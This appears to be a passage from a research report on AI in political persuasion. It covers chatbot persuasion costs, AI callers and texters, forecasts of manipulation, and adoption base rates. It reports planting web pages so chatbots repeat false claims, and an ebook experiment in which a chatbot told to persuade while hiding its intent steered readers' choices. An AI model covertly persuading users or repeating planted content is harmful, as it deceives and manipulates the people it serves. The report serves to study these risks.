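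$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

To price the chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk to it. The ads produced 55 conversations, at $3.63 each plus about 5 cents for computing. This time they assumed that the full 5-point effect would survive:

$3.68 / 0.05 = $74

Offering people $1 to talk lowered the price to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, lowered it to $48.

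The comparison assumes that only 1 percent of a video's effect survives outside a survey, but that all of the chatbot's does. When the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would survive, the median answer was 14 percent. At that rate, a video ad would cost $7 per persuaded voter, about a tenth of the chatbot's $74. Estimates from real elections give some support to the 1 percent figure, since they range from about $125 per vote for television ads in a governor's race to $365 in a presidential one. But chatbots probably lose some of their effect outside surveys too. If half survived, the chatbot's cost would rise to $147 per persuaded voter.

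The price also depends on how many people accept the invitation. A fuller version of the formula makes this visible:

cost per persuaded voter = (a/e + g + c) / d

- a is the cost of showing the invitation to one person.
- e is the share of those people who start a conversation.
- g is the average payment per conversation.
- c is the computing cost per conversation.
- d is the share of conversations that change someone's mind.

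In the test that offered $1, 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation started a conversation, so e was 1.24 percent. The ads cost $96.35, so a was about 1.2 cents per person who saw the invitation. The gift cards cost $168, or $1.65 per conversation. With 5 cents for computing and a 5-point effect, the formula gives the original $53. The next table shows what happens when fewer people respond and nothing else changes.

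| Share who start a conversation | With payment | Without payment |
|---|---|---|
| As in the tests | $53 | $74 |
| Half as many | $72 | $146 |
| One tenth as many | $223 | $727 |

A real campaign would probably get a lower response. A university ran the test ads, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other sponsors. A campaign that needs millions of conversations would also have to approach people with little interest in politics. Even in the test, only 73 of the 102 people typed a second message, and counting only those 73 raises the price from $53 to $73.

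"Persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the 5 points measure support for a policy. If a conversation moved candidate preference by 1.3 points after a month, as the American result from 2024 suggests, the cost would rise from $74 to about $283, even if every point on that scale were worth a vote. Newer models could lower the cost, since their immediate effects are larger than those of the models in this calculation.

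Scale limits chatbots more than price does. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta invitation to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. Those 57,000 people could matter if they all lived in one closely contested state, but not if they were spread across the country.

### AI callers and texting agents

Campaigns can also start the conversation. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using "Ashley", an AI caller made by Civox. Unlike a robocall, Ashley could answer voters' questions, and it told them it was an AI. Daniels lost her primary, and nobody has published a test of whether the calls changed any votes.

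AI phone calls had not become routine by the 2026 midterms. In April 2026, a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were still to come.

AI texting spread faster. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold thousands of conversations at once. The bots also record what each voter cares about, so a campaign can gain useful data even if it changes no minds. Aaron Sheeks, who runs one such platform, Akillion, said many of his clients were running for office. Others in the texting business told NPR that political texts are annoying and that AI will not improve them.

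Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used AI bots to text voters although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS News that the bots could help people feel his campaign was listening (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Campaigns often adopt a tool for fear of falling behind, but Parsi was unusual in buying one he disliked.

No published field experiment shows how many votes these texts win. The laboratory results are a poor guide because researchers paid the participants to read long replies. Most people ignore a text from a stranger, and 300-word answers on a phone may drive away the few who respond. Keeping the replies short would remove much of the advantage that AI had over the debaters.

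American law treats AI calls and AI texts differently. Under an FCC ruling made two months after Ashley's first calls, campaigns need consent to call mobile phones with an AI voice. AI texts are largely exempt from the federal consent rule because they have no voice and most texting software does not count as an automatic dialler, though phone companies require bulk senders to register. California's law against deceptive bots covers websites and apps but may not cover ordinary text messages. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

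### Firms that try to shape chatbot answers

A company or campaign can try to change what popular chatbots say about it instead of building its own. Consultants call this *answer-engine optimisation*, after search-engine optimisation, which aims to get websites to rank highly in search results. They publish pages that a chatbot is likely to find and repeat when it searches the web.

Getting chatbots to repeat false claims about small subjects can be very easy. In the BBC's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), the journalist Thomas Germain recalls getting chatbots to repeat a false claim about his talent for eating hot dogs. He reports that companies were exploiting the same weakness on a massive scale. Months later, a search specialist got Google's AI to tell people he was good at building sandcastles.

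These tricks worked partly because nobody else had written about the subject. One false page should have little influence on what a chatbot says about a presidential candidate, who appears on millions of pages, but a school board candidate may appear on only a handful. That makes small races both the easiest to manipulate and the ones where voters most need information.

Some political work of this kind is harmless. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that CampSight, which many Democratic campaigns use to check chatbots' answers, began when the progressive group Run for Something tried to find out what ChatGPT was saying about its 400 or so endorsed candidates. A candidate who responds by publishing a clear policy page helps voters as well as the campaign. NOTUS reports that even AI experts do not know how best to shape chatbots' answers, so a consultant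 who guarantees results is probably overselling.

Covert operators have also benefited from chatbots. In July 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from a Russian operation that ran fake local newspapers. Lawfare reports that the chatbots repeated the stories 31.75 percent of the time. The figure comes from older models, and because NewsGuard chose the stories, it does not show how often ordinary users encountered them.

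No American law deals specifically with planting material for chatbots to find, though laws on defamation and false advertising can apply to a page's content. The main limits therefore come from companies' own rules. In May 2026 Google edited its spam policy, suggesting that it would act against people who manipulate its AI. Google said the edit "was a clarification, not any change in approach". A site that breaks the rules risks a lower ranking or removal from search results, according to the BBC.

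### Advertising inside the conversation

AI companies are expensive to run, so they have a strong reason to sell ads. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) states that all chatbot vendors are working on ads. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing labelled ads with some American ChatGPT users, keeping the ads separate from the answers. Letting advertisers pay for the chatbot's recommendation itself would be a more powerful method.

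*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested several ways of promoting books to 2,012 regular ebook readers. Each person chose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so about 20 percent of people would choose a promoted book by chance. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

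| Method of promotion | Chose a promoted book (percent) | Accuracy in spotting promotion (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, promoted books listed first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

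Putting promoted books first had little effect, but when the chatbot argued for them, people chose one nearly three times as often as on the search page. Labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. A chatbot that hid its intent persuaded fewer people.

The books were free, so choosing one was not the same as buying it. When people could take $1 instead of the book, about two thirds did, whichever method had promoted it. The chatbot was very good at steering people between books but did not make them want a book more. Subliminal advertising could at best have done the same, but the chatbot's effect was large and easy to measure. The effect would probably be smaller for an expensive purchase, or when people already prefer a brand.

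In a survey of 48 people in April 2025, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65 percent considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4 percent acceptable. A survey this small is only a rough guide, and people have put up with ads they disliked in many other free services.

Existing consumer law covers much of this. The US Federal Trade Commission treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent advice, and EU law bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. Both mainly result in disclosure, which did little to protect people in the experiment. A paid political message in a chatbot would also fall under the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, which requires labels and limits targeting. The United States has no comparable federal law for political ads in chatbots.

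## Which forecasts of manipulation were too high or too low

In experiments, chatbots have changed more minds than sceptics expected in 2023, but there is still little sign in everyday life of the mass manipulation that others feared. Both sides were partly right, so comparing their forecasts fairly requires a scoring rule.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast counts only if it named a technology, an effect and roughly a date. "AI could threaten democracy" doesn't qualify. A warning about a coming election has a date built in, and a warning about a technology already in use, such as radio in the 1930s, counts as a forecast for the next few years. Each forecast gets four separate scores:

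- Use: did campaigns, companies or covert operators adopt the technology as widely as the forecaster expected?
- Power: did it change people's minds as much as expected?
- Other harm: did the forecaster foresee damage that doesn't depend on changing minds, such as lost privacy, harassment or fraud?
- Timing: did the effect arrive when expected?

| What people predicted | Use | Power | Other harm | Timing |
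|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio propaganda would be irresistible (1930s) | About right | Too high | Too high (mass panic) | About right for use |
| Television would sell candidates like soap (1952) | About right | Too high | No clear forecast | About right for use |
| Hidden messages would control buyers and voters (1957) | Too high | Too high | No clear forecast | Never happened |
| Tested messages could swing the 2012 election | About right | Too high | Too low (misled donors) | About right for use |
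| Personality profiles would control votes (2016–18) | About right | Too high | Too low (privacy) | About right for use |
| Fake accounts would swing elections (2016–18) | About right | Too high | Unclear (distrust) | About right for use |

All six forecasts overestimated the power of manipulation, but five were roughly right about its use. These are famous alarms, though, which are more likely to be exaggerated than forecasts picked at random. Scholars have also underestimated the media's influence, as when they took Lazarsfeld's study of the 1940 election as proof that the media barely change votes.

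### Fake videos and automatic writing

In February 2018, 26 researchers published a long list of ways in which criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecasts came due in early 2023. Their political threats included:

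- realistic fake videos of leaders making inflammatory comments;
- personalised disinformation for people in closely contested districts;
- software that finds influential people, whom a campaign can then mislead or win over with offers;
- floods of false or distracting posts that make real information harder to find.

The forecast about fake videos was right and roughly on time. A fake video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender appeared in March 2022, and an AI copy of Donald Trump's voice appeared in a campaign ad in July 2023. GoLaxy's profiles of members of Congress resemble the third threat, though the company's documents became public only in 2025.

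Personalised messages have been less powerful than forecast. Brundage and colleagues thought AI might let groups send "precisely the right message at precisely the right time", but in most of the larger experiments since, tailoring messages has added little or nothing to their effect. Covert operators have produced plenty of fake posts, but most had few readers, and there is no good evidence that they have crowded out real news during an election.

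Calling a threat "plausible" is also a weak forecast, because a threat that never appears may still have been plausible. The paper also contradicted itself, stating first that even crude political bots had shown an ability to influence beliefs, then that it was unclear how far bots shaped public opinion. Later studies of Russia's Twitter accounts support the second statement.

Their most accurate warning was that good forgeries would make real evidence easier to deny. The experiments on the "liar's dividend" have since supported it, at least for scandals that people had only read about.

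OpenAI acted on similar worries a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam.

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. During those nine months, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, monitored forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but nobody with the skill or resources to do much. They attributed this talk, which had declined by mid-May, to media coverage of the announcement. They concluded that unskilled users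 were a less immediate threat than they had thought. In a survey, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

The forecast of machine-written propaganda was several years early. Precautions are unlikely to explain the delay, since anyone could use the full GPT-2 model from November 2019 and no wave of such propaganda followed. Solaiman and colleagues expected that an easy public tool for producing text would eventually let unskilled people cause harm, but could not say when. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was such a tool, and covert operators were using AI to write comments within about a year.

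By 2026 operators were also producing fake news articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping that October. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write copy, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. This confirms the 2019 forecast that operators would use language models, but publication doesn't show that any readers changed their minds.

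### Slow progress or superhuman persuasion

Other forecasters were more concerned about AI that could argue for whatever its owner wanted. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI propaganda tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true. He thought AI propaganda was unlikely to drive the world insane. The essay gave no date, but about a year later he told a reader that he was thinking of roughly five years.

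This forecast looks about right for everyday life so far, but progress in the laboratory has been faster than "gradual and slow" suggests. Newer chatbots have been more persuasive there than campaign videos, which older chatbots had only matched. He also wondered whether chatbots would ever become a big deal as persuasion tools. In the largest experiments, they have since been more persuasive than written messages.

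His forecast about defences has a mixed record. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026. According to Ahmed, who worked on the study, the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Telling people that AI wrote an argument, or that an ad targets their personality, has also done little to make the argument or ad less persuasive.

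Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, made unusually detailed forecasts. She defined three kinds of persuasive AI and estimated the chance that each would be technically possible, with about $100 million of extra work, at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans:

| Kind of AI | What it could do to a typical person, with a 50 percent chance of success | Chance that it would be possible in time (percent) |
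|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Become their most trusted source for the next few days, although they know it may be lying | 15 |
| Companion | Form an emotional bond over some months and influence them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30 |
| Assistant | Become their preferred adviser and filter much of the information they receive | 30 |

She called these numbers "very made-up". They are also hard to score because their deadline is another uncertain event, not a date. Even a clear outcome would reveal little about her skill, because it takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30 percent forecast therefore scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

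Barnes's scenarios for five years ahead, around the end of 2026, are easier to check. In the central scenario, people depend on AI assistants that are useful but obviously limited and tend to support whatever a user already believes. In the pessimistic scenario, about 30 percent of young single people regularly talk to a romantic chatbot, and marketers pay to have chatbots promote their products. In the optimistic scenario, only about 5 percent of the population use romantic chatbots. Together, the scenarios cover so many possibilities that reality was likely to resemble one of them.

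The central scenario best fits the evidence on use and trust. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information through an AI search summary. Only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source of election information. People may rely on AI more than they admit, but this is far less trust than Barnes's highly competent persuader would inspire.

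The eight-week trial of hidden persuasion moved opinion by only about 1 point, which is also evidence against forecasts of very persuasive assistants. But the trial's assistant followed cautious instructions and did not act as a companion, so Barnes's forecast about emotional bonds remains largely untested. Advertising has so far been milder than in her pessimistic scenario, since OpenAI began by testing labelled ads that it kept separate from ChatGPT's answers.

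Barnes was right that developers could train AI on what changes people's minds, but she seems to have overestimated the cost. At $20 an hour, she calculated, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations:

$100,000,000 / $20 × 6 = 30,000,000

Hackenburg and colleagues later needed only about 56,000 conversations to make a small model much more persuasive. At Barnes's prices, that many conversations would cost less than $200,000, which many influence firms could afford.

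Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the boldest forecast. In an October 2023 post quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The forecast fails the scoring rule because he predicted an order of events but gave no date.

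Read literally, Altman's forecast of "superhuman" persuasion was right. AI beat elite human debaters in written conversations, though only when it could write faster and at greater length. If "superhuman" means talking people into things no human could, there is no good evidence for it yet. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Most experiments test deliberate persuasion, so they provide little evidence about the accidental kind.

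### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Six weeks before the American election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to the Brookings Institution.

Some warnings were almost impossible to get wrong. *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) presented opposing views. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the election but that nobody knew by how much, a forecast that even one changed vote would make true.

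In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the fears against every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that producing similar material without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

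Cruder fakes were much more common than AI-made ones. Someone cut the word "not" from a video of Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project collected false claims from the American election and found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made material.

The review is better evidence about cost than about effects. WIRED could include only cases that somebody had noticed, and a fake that reached millions of people counts the same as one that reached a hundred. A few hundred dollars is a small obstacle to making one fake, but 1,000 fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000 without AI.

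Other accounts of 2024 also found less harm than people had feared. According to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, the fake Biden call in New Hampshire stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the most prominent false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI. Daniel Schiff, who studies how politicians exploit doubt about real evidence, still thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Brookings agreed that the worst predictions had failed but argued that there was too little data to conclude that AI had not mattered. The forecasts for 2024 were therefore too high about how much AI would be used, and probably also about how much effect it would have.

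Known spending on AI-made political ads in the United States rose from about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle to more than $137 million by October 2026, according to figures that Xinhua reported. The 2024 count was weak, but anyone who had concluded that campaigns had little use for AI would still have been wrong by the next election.

Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that better tools would not make false political claims much more effective, because the hard parts were reaching people and finding an audience that wanted to believe the claim. The 2026 ads are consistent with the point about reaching people, since advertisers mostly reached voters as they had before, by paying for the audience. It is still unknown whether the ads changed minds.

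### What the sceptics missed

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued before the 2024 elections that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. It considered the worries that AI would produce more false content, better false content, and content tailored to each reader.

On the first worry, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people read. False stories were already free and plentiful, and a small group of very active partisans read most of them. The record of covert operations up to 2026 supports this, since AI raised their output without a comparable rise in readers. The sceptics were also mostly right about tailoring, which has added little even to chatbots' persuasiveness.

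Their argument about quality is less convincing. AI can improve reliable news as well as false stories. Because most people see so little misinformation, they calculated that false content would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much appeal as reliable content to outweigh the improvement in reliable news. For someone who reads 98 reliable stories and 2 false ones a month, if AI makes each reliable story 1 percent more convincing, it would have to make each false one 49 percent more convincing to have the same total effect (98 × 1 = 2 × 49). But a more convincing story about interest rates doesn't rebut a false accusation against a candidate, so the two effects need not cancel out.

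The largest omission by Simon and colleagues was conversation with chatbots. In a footnote, they mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but they left this out of their analysis as "entirely speculative". Within about two years, experiments had found large effects from a single short chat with no prior relationship. They therefore underestimated how much a chatbot could influence someone willing to talk to it. They may still be right that such conversations will rarely change votes, and they limited their argument to wealthy democracies with competitive media.

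### Why alarm tends to run high

People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which is one cause of exaggerated alarm. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this tendency the *third-person effect* in 1983. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. There was no sign that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but their white officers withdrew the unit the next day, apparently reacting to an effect they had only imagined.

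The same habit can lead people who are sure they would never fall for a deepfake to demand regulation. They may be right about themselves, because some people are easier to fool than others. But most people cannot be harder to fool than the typical person, so a survey showing widespread fear of manipulation is poor evidence that manipulation is widespread.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes why the same fears keep returning. A new technology becomes popular, and parents, journalists and politicians worry about it. Politicians ask scientists for answers, but the scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on work about earlier technologies. Good evidence takes years to collect, and by then public attention has moved to something newer. Orben wrote mainly about fears for children, from radio to social media, but political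 fears have followed a similar course. Kapoor and Narayanan trace worries about faked pictures back to photo retouching. Retouching led to a bill in 1912 that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent, but the bill died in the Senate.

Vendors make the problem worse, because a frightening description of a product can also advertise it. James Vicary and Cambridge Analytica both boasted of powers that they never demonstrated, and critics repeated the boasts as evidence of danger. Altman's remark deserves similar caution, since he runs a company that sells persuasive software. OpenAI's warnings may still be sincere, because it held back GPT-2 for nine months when it could have boasted of the model's power without delaying the release.

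High forecasts are sometimes reasonable. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking even when the chance of that loss is only 5 percent, because the expected saving is $2.5 million. Nineteen out of twenty such warnings would be false alarms. The calculation changes if the warnings themselves do damage, and Simon and colleagues argue that excessive warnings can reduce people's trust in accurate news.

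### Harm that averages hide

Forecasters have more often underestimated harm that doesn't depend on changing votes. Averages can easily hide this harm. If a deceptive campaign reaches a million people and seriously hurts 100 of them, the rate is 0.01 percent, far too small for a survey to detect. Such small groups include the donors who were charged every week because of pre-ticked boxes and the French candidates who were accused of crimes on anonymous websites.

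Deepfakes harmed individuals before they became common in politics. In late 2017, people on Reddit began posting pornographic videos with other people's faces added. Brundage and colleagues noticed this but discussed it mainly as an early sign that the public might stop trusting video, rather than as a harm to the people shown. Kapoor and Narayanan, and the three sceptics of 2023, acknowledged that nonconsensual sexual images were a serious problem but set it aside because their subject was misinformation. That was a reasonable limit for an article, but readers who remember only that the fears were "overblown" will underestimate the harm the technology has done.

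People can also lose privacy without changing their opinions, as tens of millions did when Cambridge Analytica obtained their Facebook data. An experiment that measures only votes would not detect this harm. AI assistants may collect far more revealing information, because people tell them about their health, work and relationships.

Forecasts of damage to trust are harder to score. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start doubting what is real. If people become less willing to believe fake videos but still accept genuine ones, they have become better judges. If they doubt both equally, a politician caught on camera can more easily dismiss the video as fake. Surveys that measure only whether people worry about fakes cannot distinguish these cases. A proper test would show people a mix of real and fake material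 every year and record how often they accept each.

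## What the base rates predict for AI

Past technologies give a starting point for forecasting how campaigns will use AI, how far it will move voters and when lawmakers will respond. The table below gives each technology's adoption lags, measured effect and regulatory lag, counting only American rules. The medians exclude the AI row, which is for comparison.

| Technology | Years to first major campaign | Years to routine use | Measured effect | Years to first US rule |
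|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 4 | 8 | Persuasion rates of 3 to 37 percent | 3 (equal terms for candidates) |
| Television spots | 11 | 15 | 0.02–0.03 points of vote share per 100 extra presidential ads | 20 (spending cap) |
| Subliminal advertising | 43 | never | No reliable effect | 16 (FCC policy statement) |
| Mailing lists and phone calls | 6 | 18 | 0.28 points for mail and 0.58 for calls and visits, neither clearly above zero | 10 (consent for recorded calls) |
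| Fundraising email | 5 | 20 | Best version raised 4.6 times as much money as a weak one; no estimate for votes | none after 26 |
| Online microtargeting | 1 | 10 | No detectable effect from removing all political ads for six weeks | none after 18 |
| Fake accounts | 3 | 14 | −0.18 points for the candidate they favoured (−1.15 to 0.78) | 10 (California's bot law) |
| AI | under 1 | 2.5 for office work; not yet for ads or talking to voters | About 4 points on a candidate scale after one paid conversation; 1 point on a policy after eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Some state laws came first; no general federal rule after 3 |

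Some of these dates are debatable. The 43-year figure for subliminal advertising is based on one television ad, the "rats" spot of 2000. The 20 years for email end in 2015, when most campaigns were testing their appeals, but campaigns were routinely sending email before then.

### How much seven cases can support

The median technology took 5 years to reach a major campaign and 15 to become routine, and the median American rule took 16 years. These figures count a technology that never became routine, or that still has no rule, as slower than the median. The next table shows the medians without radio or subliminal advertising.

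| Cases | First use (median years) | Routine use (median years) | US rule (median years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Without radio | 5.5 | 16.5 | 17–18 |
| Without subliminal advertising | 4.5 | 14.5 | 14–15 |

The medians for adoption hardly move, but six technologies are too few to estimate the true median precisely. Suppose the six that became routine were a random sample of all such technologies. Each would have an even chance of being slower or faster than the true median, so the chance that all six fall on the same side of it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3 percent. To be about 97 percent confident of including the true median, a forecaster would have to quote the whole range, from 8 to 20 years. The share that became routine is just as uncertain. Six out of seven is 86 percent, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42 to 99.6 percent.

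The real uncertainty is greater because the cases are famous ones, not a random sample, and several overlap. Email, microtargeting and fake accounts spread through many of the same elections, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

The median time to regulation depends heavily on which media and which jurisdictions' rules are included. Leaving out email and microtargeting, which have no federal rule yet, would cut it from 16 years to 10. Counting the earliest rule in the United States, Britain or the European Union would also cut it to 10, since Britain banned political television ads before its first commercial channel opened.

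The effects can't be combined into a median because some are persuasion rates, some are points of vote share and some are dollars of donations. For a forecast about votes, the most useful comparison is campaign contact late in a general election, which has an average effect close to zero.

### What sets the pace of adoption

Campaigns tend to adopt new tools in jumps because elections impose deadlines. If a presidential campaign ignores a tool, its party must wait four years for another chance. Facebook's ad system opened a year before the 2008 election, and Obama's campaign used it straight away. The median time to routine use is fifteen years, which gives campaigns only three or four presidential elections to try a tool, see a rival win with it and hire people who understand it.

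Epstein's *The Only Constant Is Change* divides American political communication into four long periods, the elite, mass, broadcast and information orders, separated by short revolutions. In each revolution, a new technology spreads, political organisations choose whether to use it, and new norms, rules and institutions then form around it. Epstein treats the choice as the most important phase, because organisations facing the same technology often decide differently.

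In *The revolution will not be televised anymore*, Epstein (2011) examined earlier campaigns and the websites of 2010 Senate candidates to see which campaigns innovate first. Challengers, campaigns with more resources and campaigns in competitive races tended to move earlier. Some early uses of AI fit the finding about challengers. According to *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat who ran against Joe Biden in 2024, made heavy use of AI avatars and won the primary in American Samoa. Two long-shot challengers to a Virginia congressman debated an AI version of him after he declined to appear. Such candidates have little to lose and need the publicity, so their experiments are poor evidence of what most campaigns will do.

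Parties can be slow to copy a winning campaign. Kreiss (2016), in *Prototype Politics*, found that the Democrats' lead in digital campaigning lasted for two presidential elections. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, by contrast, argued that presidential campaigns soon match each other's innovations, as they did with radio, television and direct mail. Kreiss argues that a party changes course after losing an election it thinks it should have won. Its members then look for a *prototype*, a campaign that seems to show a new way of winning.

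Howard Dean's 2004 campaign became the Democrats' model after John Kerry lost that November, even though Dean had lost the nomination. Republicans did not rethink how they campaigned after John McCain lost in 2008, because they blamed his defeat largely on conditions that no campaign could have changed. They did rethink it after Mitt Romney lost in 2012, because they believed he should have won.

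Staff then carry the methods to other campaigns. Kreiss traced 629 people who worked on technology, digital media or data for presidential campaigns between 2004 and 2012. Democrats hired 507 of them and Republicans 123, with one person working for both. By May 2014, 65 of the Democrats (13 percent) had founded 67 firms and other organisations, and 14 of the Republicans (11 percent) had founded 15, so the Democrats' lead came mostly from hiring more people. More than a third of Obama's 54-person analytics team in 2012 joined one firm, Civis Analytics, which sold its services to other Democrats.

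Fear of backlash slows adoption. Axios reported in April 2026 that the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. Money and habit also slow adoption. In Campaigns & Elections' *How Tech, Money and Culture Are Shaping the Future of Politics*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson recalls that around 2010 his team considered it a win when a client let them spend $25,000 on digital ads.

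### AI on the same scale

AI reached a major campaign faster than any earlier technology in the table. Whether its use has become routine depends on the task. The base rate for media was a poor predictor of how soon consultants would adopt AI as office software. Routine use would have come in 2037 if it had taken fifteen years from ChatGPT's release, and in 2030 even at radio's pace, but most consultants were using AI every week by the spring of 2025.

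Much of this use is shallow. In the AAPC survey of March 2026, 75 percent of consultants used AI for standalone tasks such as asking a chatbot a question. Only 43 percent had integrated it into their daily work, and 11 percent called it a core part of what they sold to clients.

Many insiders expected a rush to AI before the 2024 election, but adoption fell short, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*. In a later survey of 68 campaign professionals, described in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 74 percent thought AI would be essential for competing within an election cycle or two. They may be right about office work, but people who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues.

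AI also lacks a prototype. Schneier and Sanders argued in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025) that no candidate had yet done with AI what Obama did with social media in 2008. The 2026 midterms did not clearly produce a prototype, since Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost many races. If the party blames its losses on the national mood, as it did in 2008, Kreiss's theory predicts little change. If it decides it should have won, it may study Democrats such as James Talarico, who advertised that he had not used AI.

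### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The forecasts below start from the past cases and AI's record of adoption. The next sections cover reasons to think AI is different and adjust the numbers. Each range reflects how far reasonable people might disagree, and its midpoint can be scored later as a single forecast.

| Event | Chance by November 2028 (percent) | Chance by November 2030 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
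| At least 90 percent of consultants in an AAPC survey use AI weekly | 80–92 | 85–95 |
| At least half of them actively use agentic tools | 60–80 | 80–92 |
| More than half of major-party Senate campaigns use AI agents to talk with voters | 15–35 | 30–55 |
| AI contact late in a general election moves vote choice by at least 2 points among people who hold a conversation | 5–10 | 5–12 |
| The same contact moves vote choice by at least 0.5 points among everyone the campaign messages | 1–4 | 2–5 |
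| A federal rule generally requires labels on AI content in political ads | 5–15 | 15–30 |
| A new EU rule aimed at chatbot persuasion in elections is in force | 2–6 | 8–20 |

**Internal use.** Weekly use was already 83 percent in March 2026, and 85 percent of consultants expected to use AI more in the midterms than they had in 2024. The main risk to the first forecast is that a minority will never take it up.

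Agentic tools have further to go, since only 13 percent of consultants actively used them. A rough projection can borrow the growth in daily use, which rose from 34 to 57 percent in about ten and a half months. The odds of daily use (users divided by non-users) went from 34/66 to 57/43, a rise of about 2.6 times. If the odds of using agents rise equally fast three times in a row, which takes the projection to late 2028, the result is:

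13/87 × 2.57³ ≈ 2.5, or about 72 percent of consultants

Agents may spread more slowly than chatbots, because a mistake can send the wrong message to thousands of voters. But agents are improving quickly, and many consultants will get them through software they already pay for.

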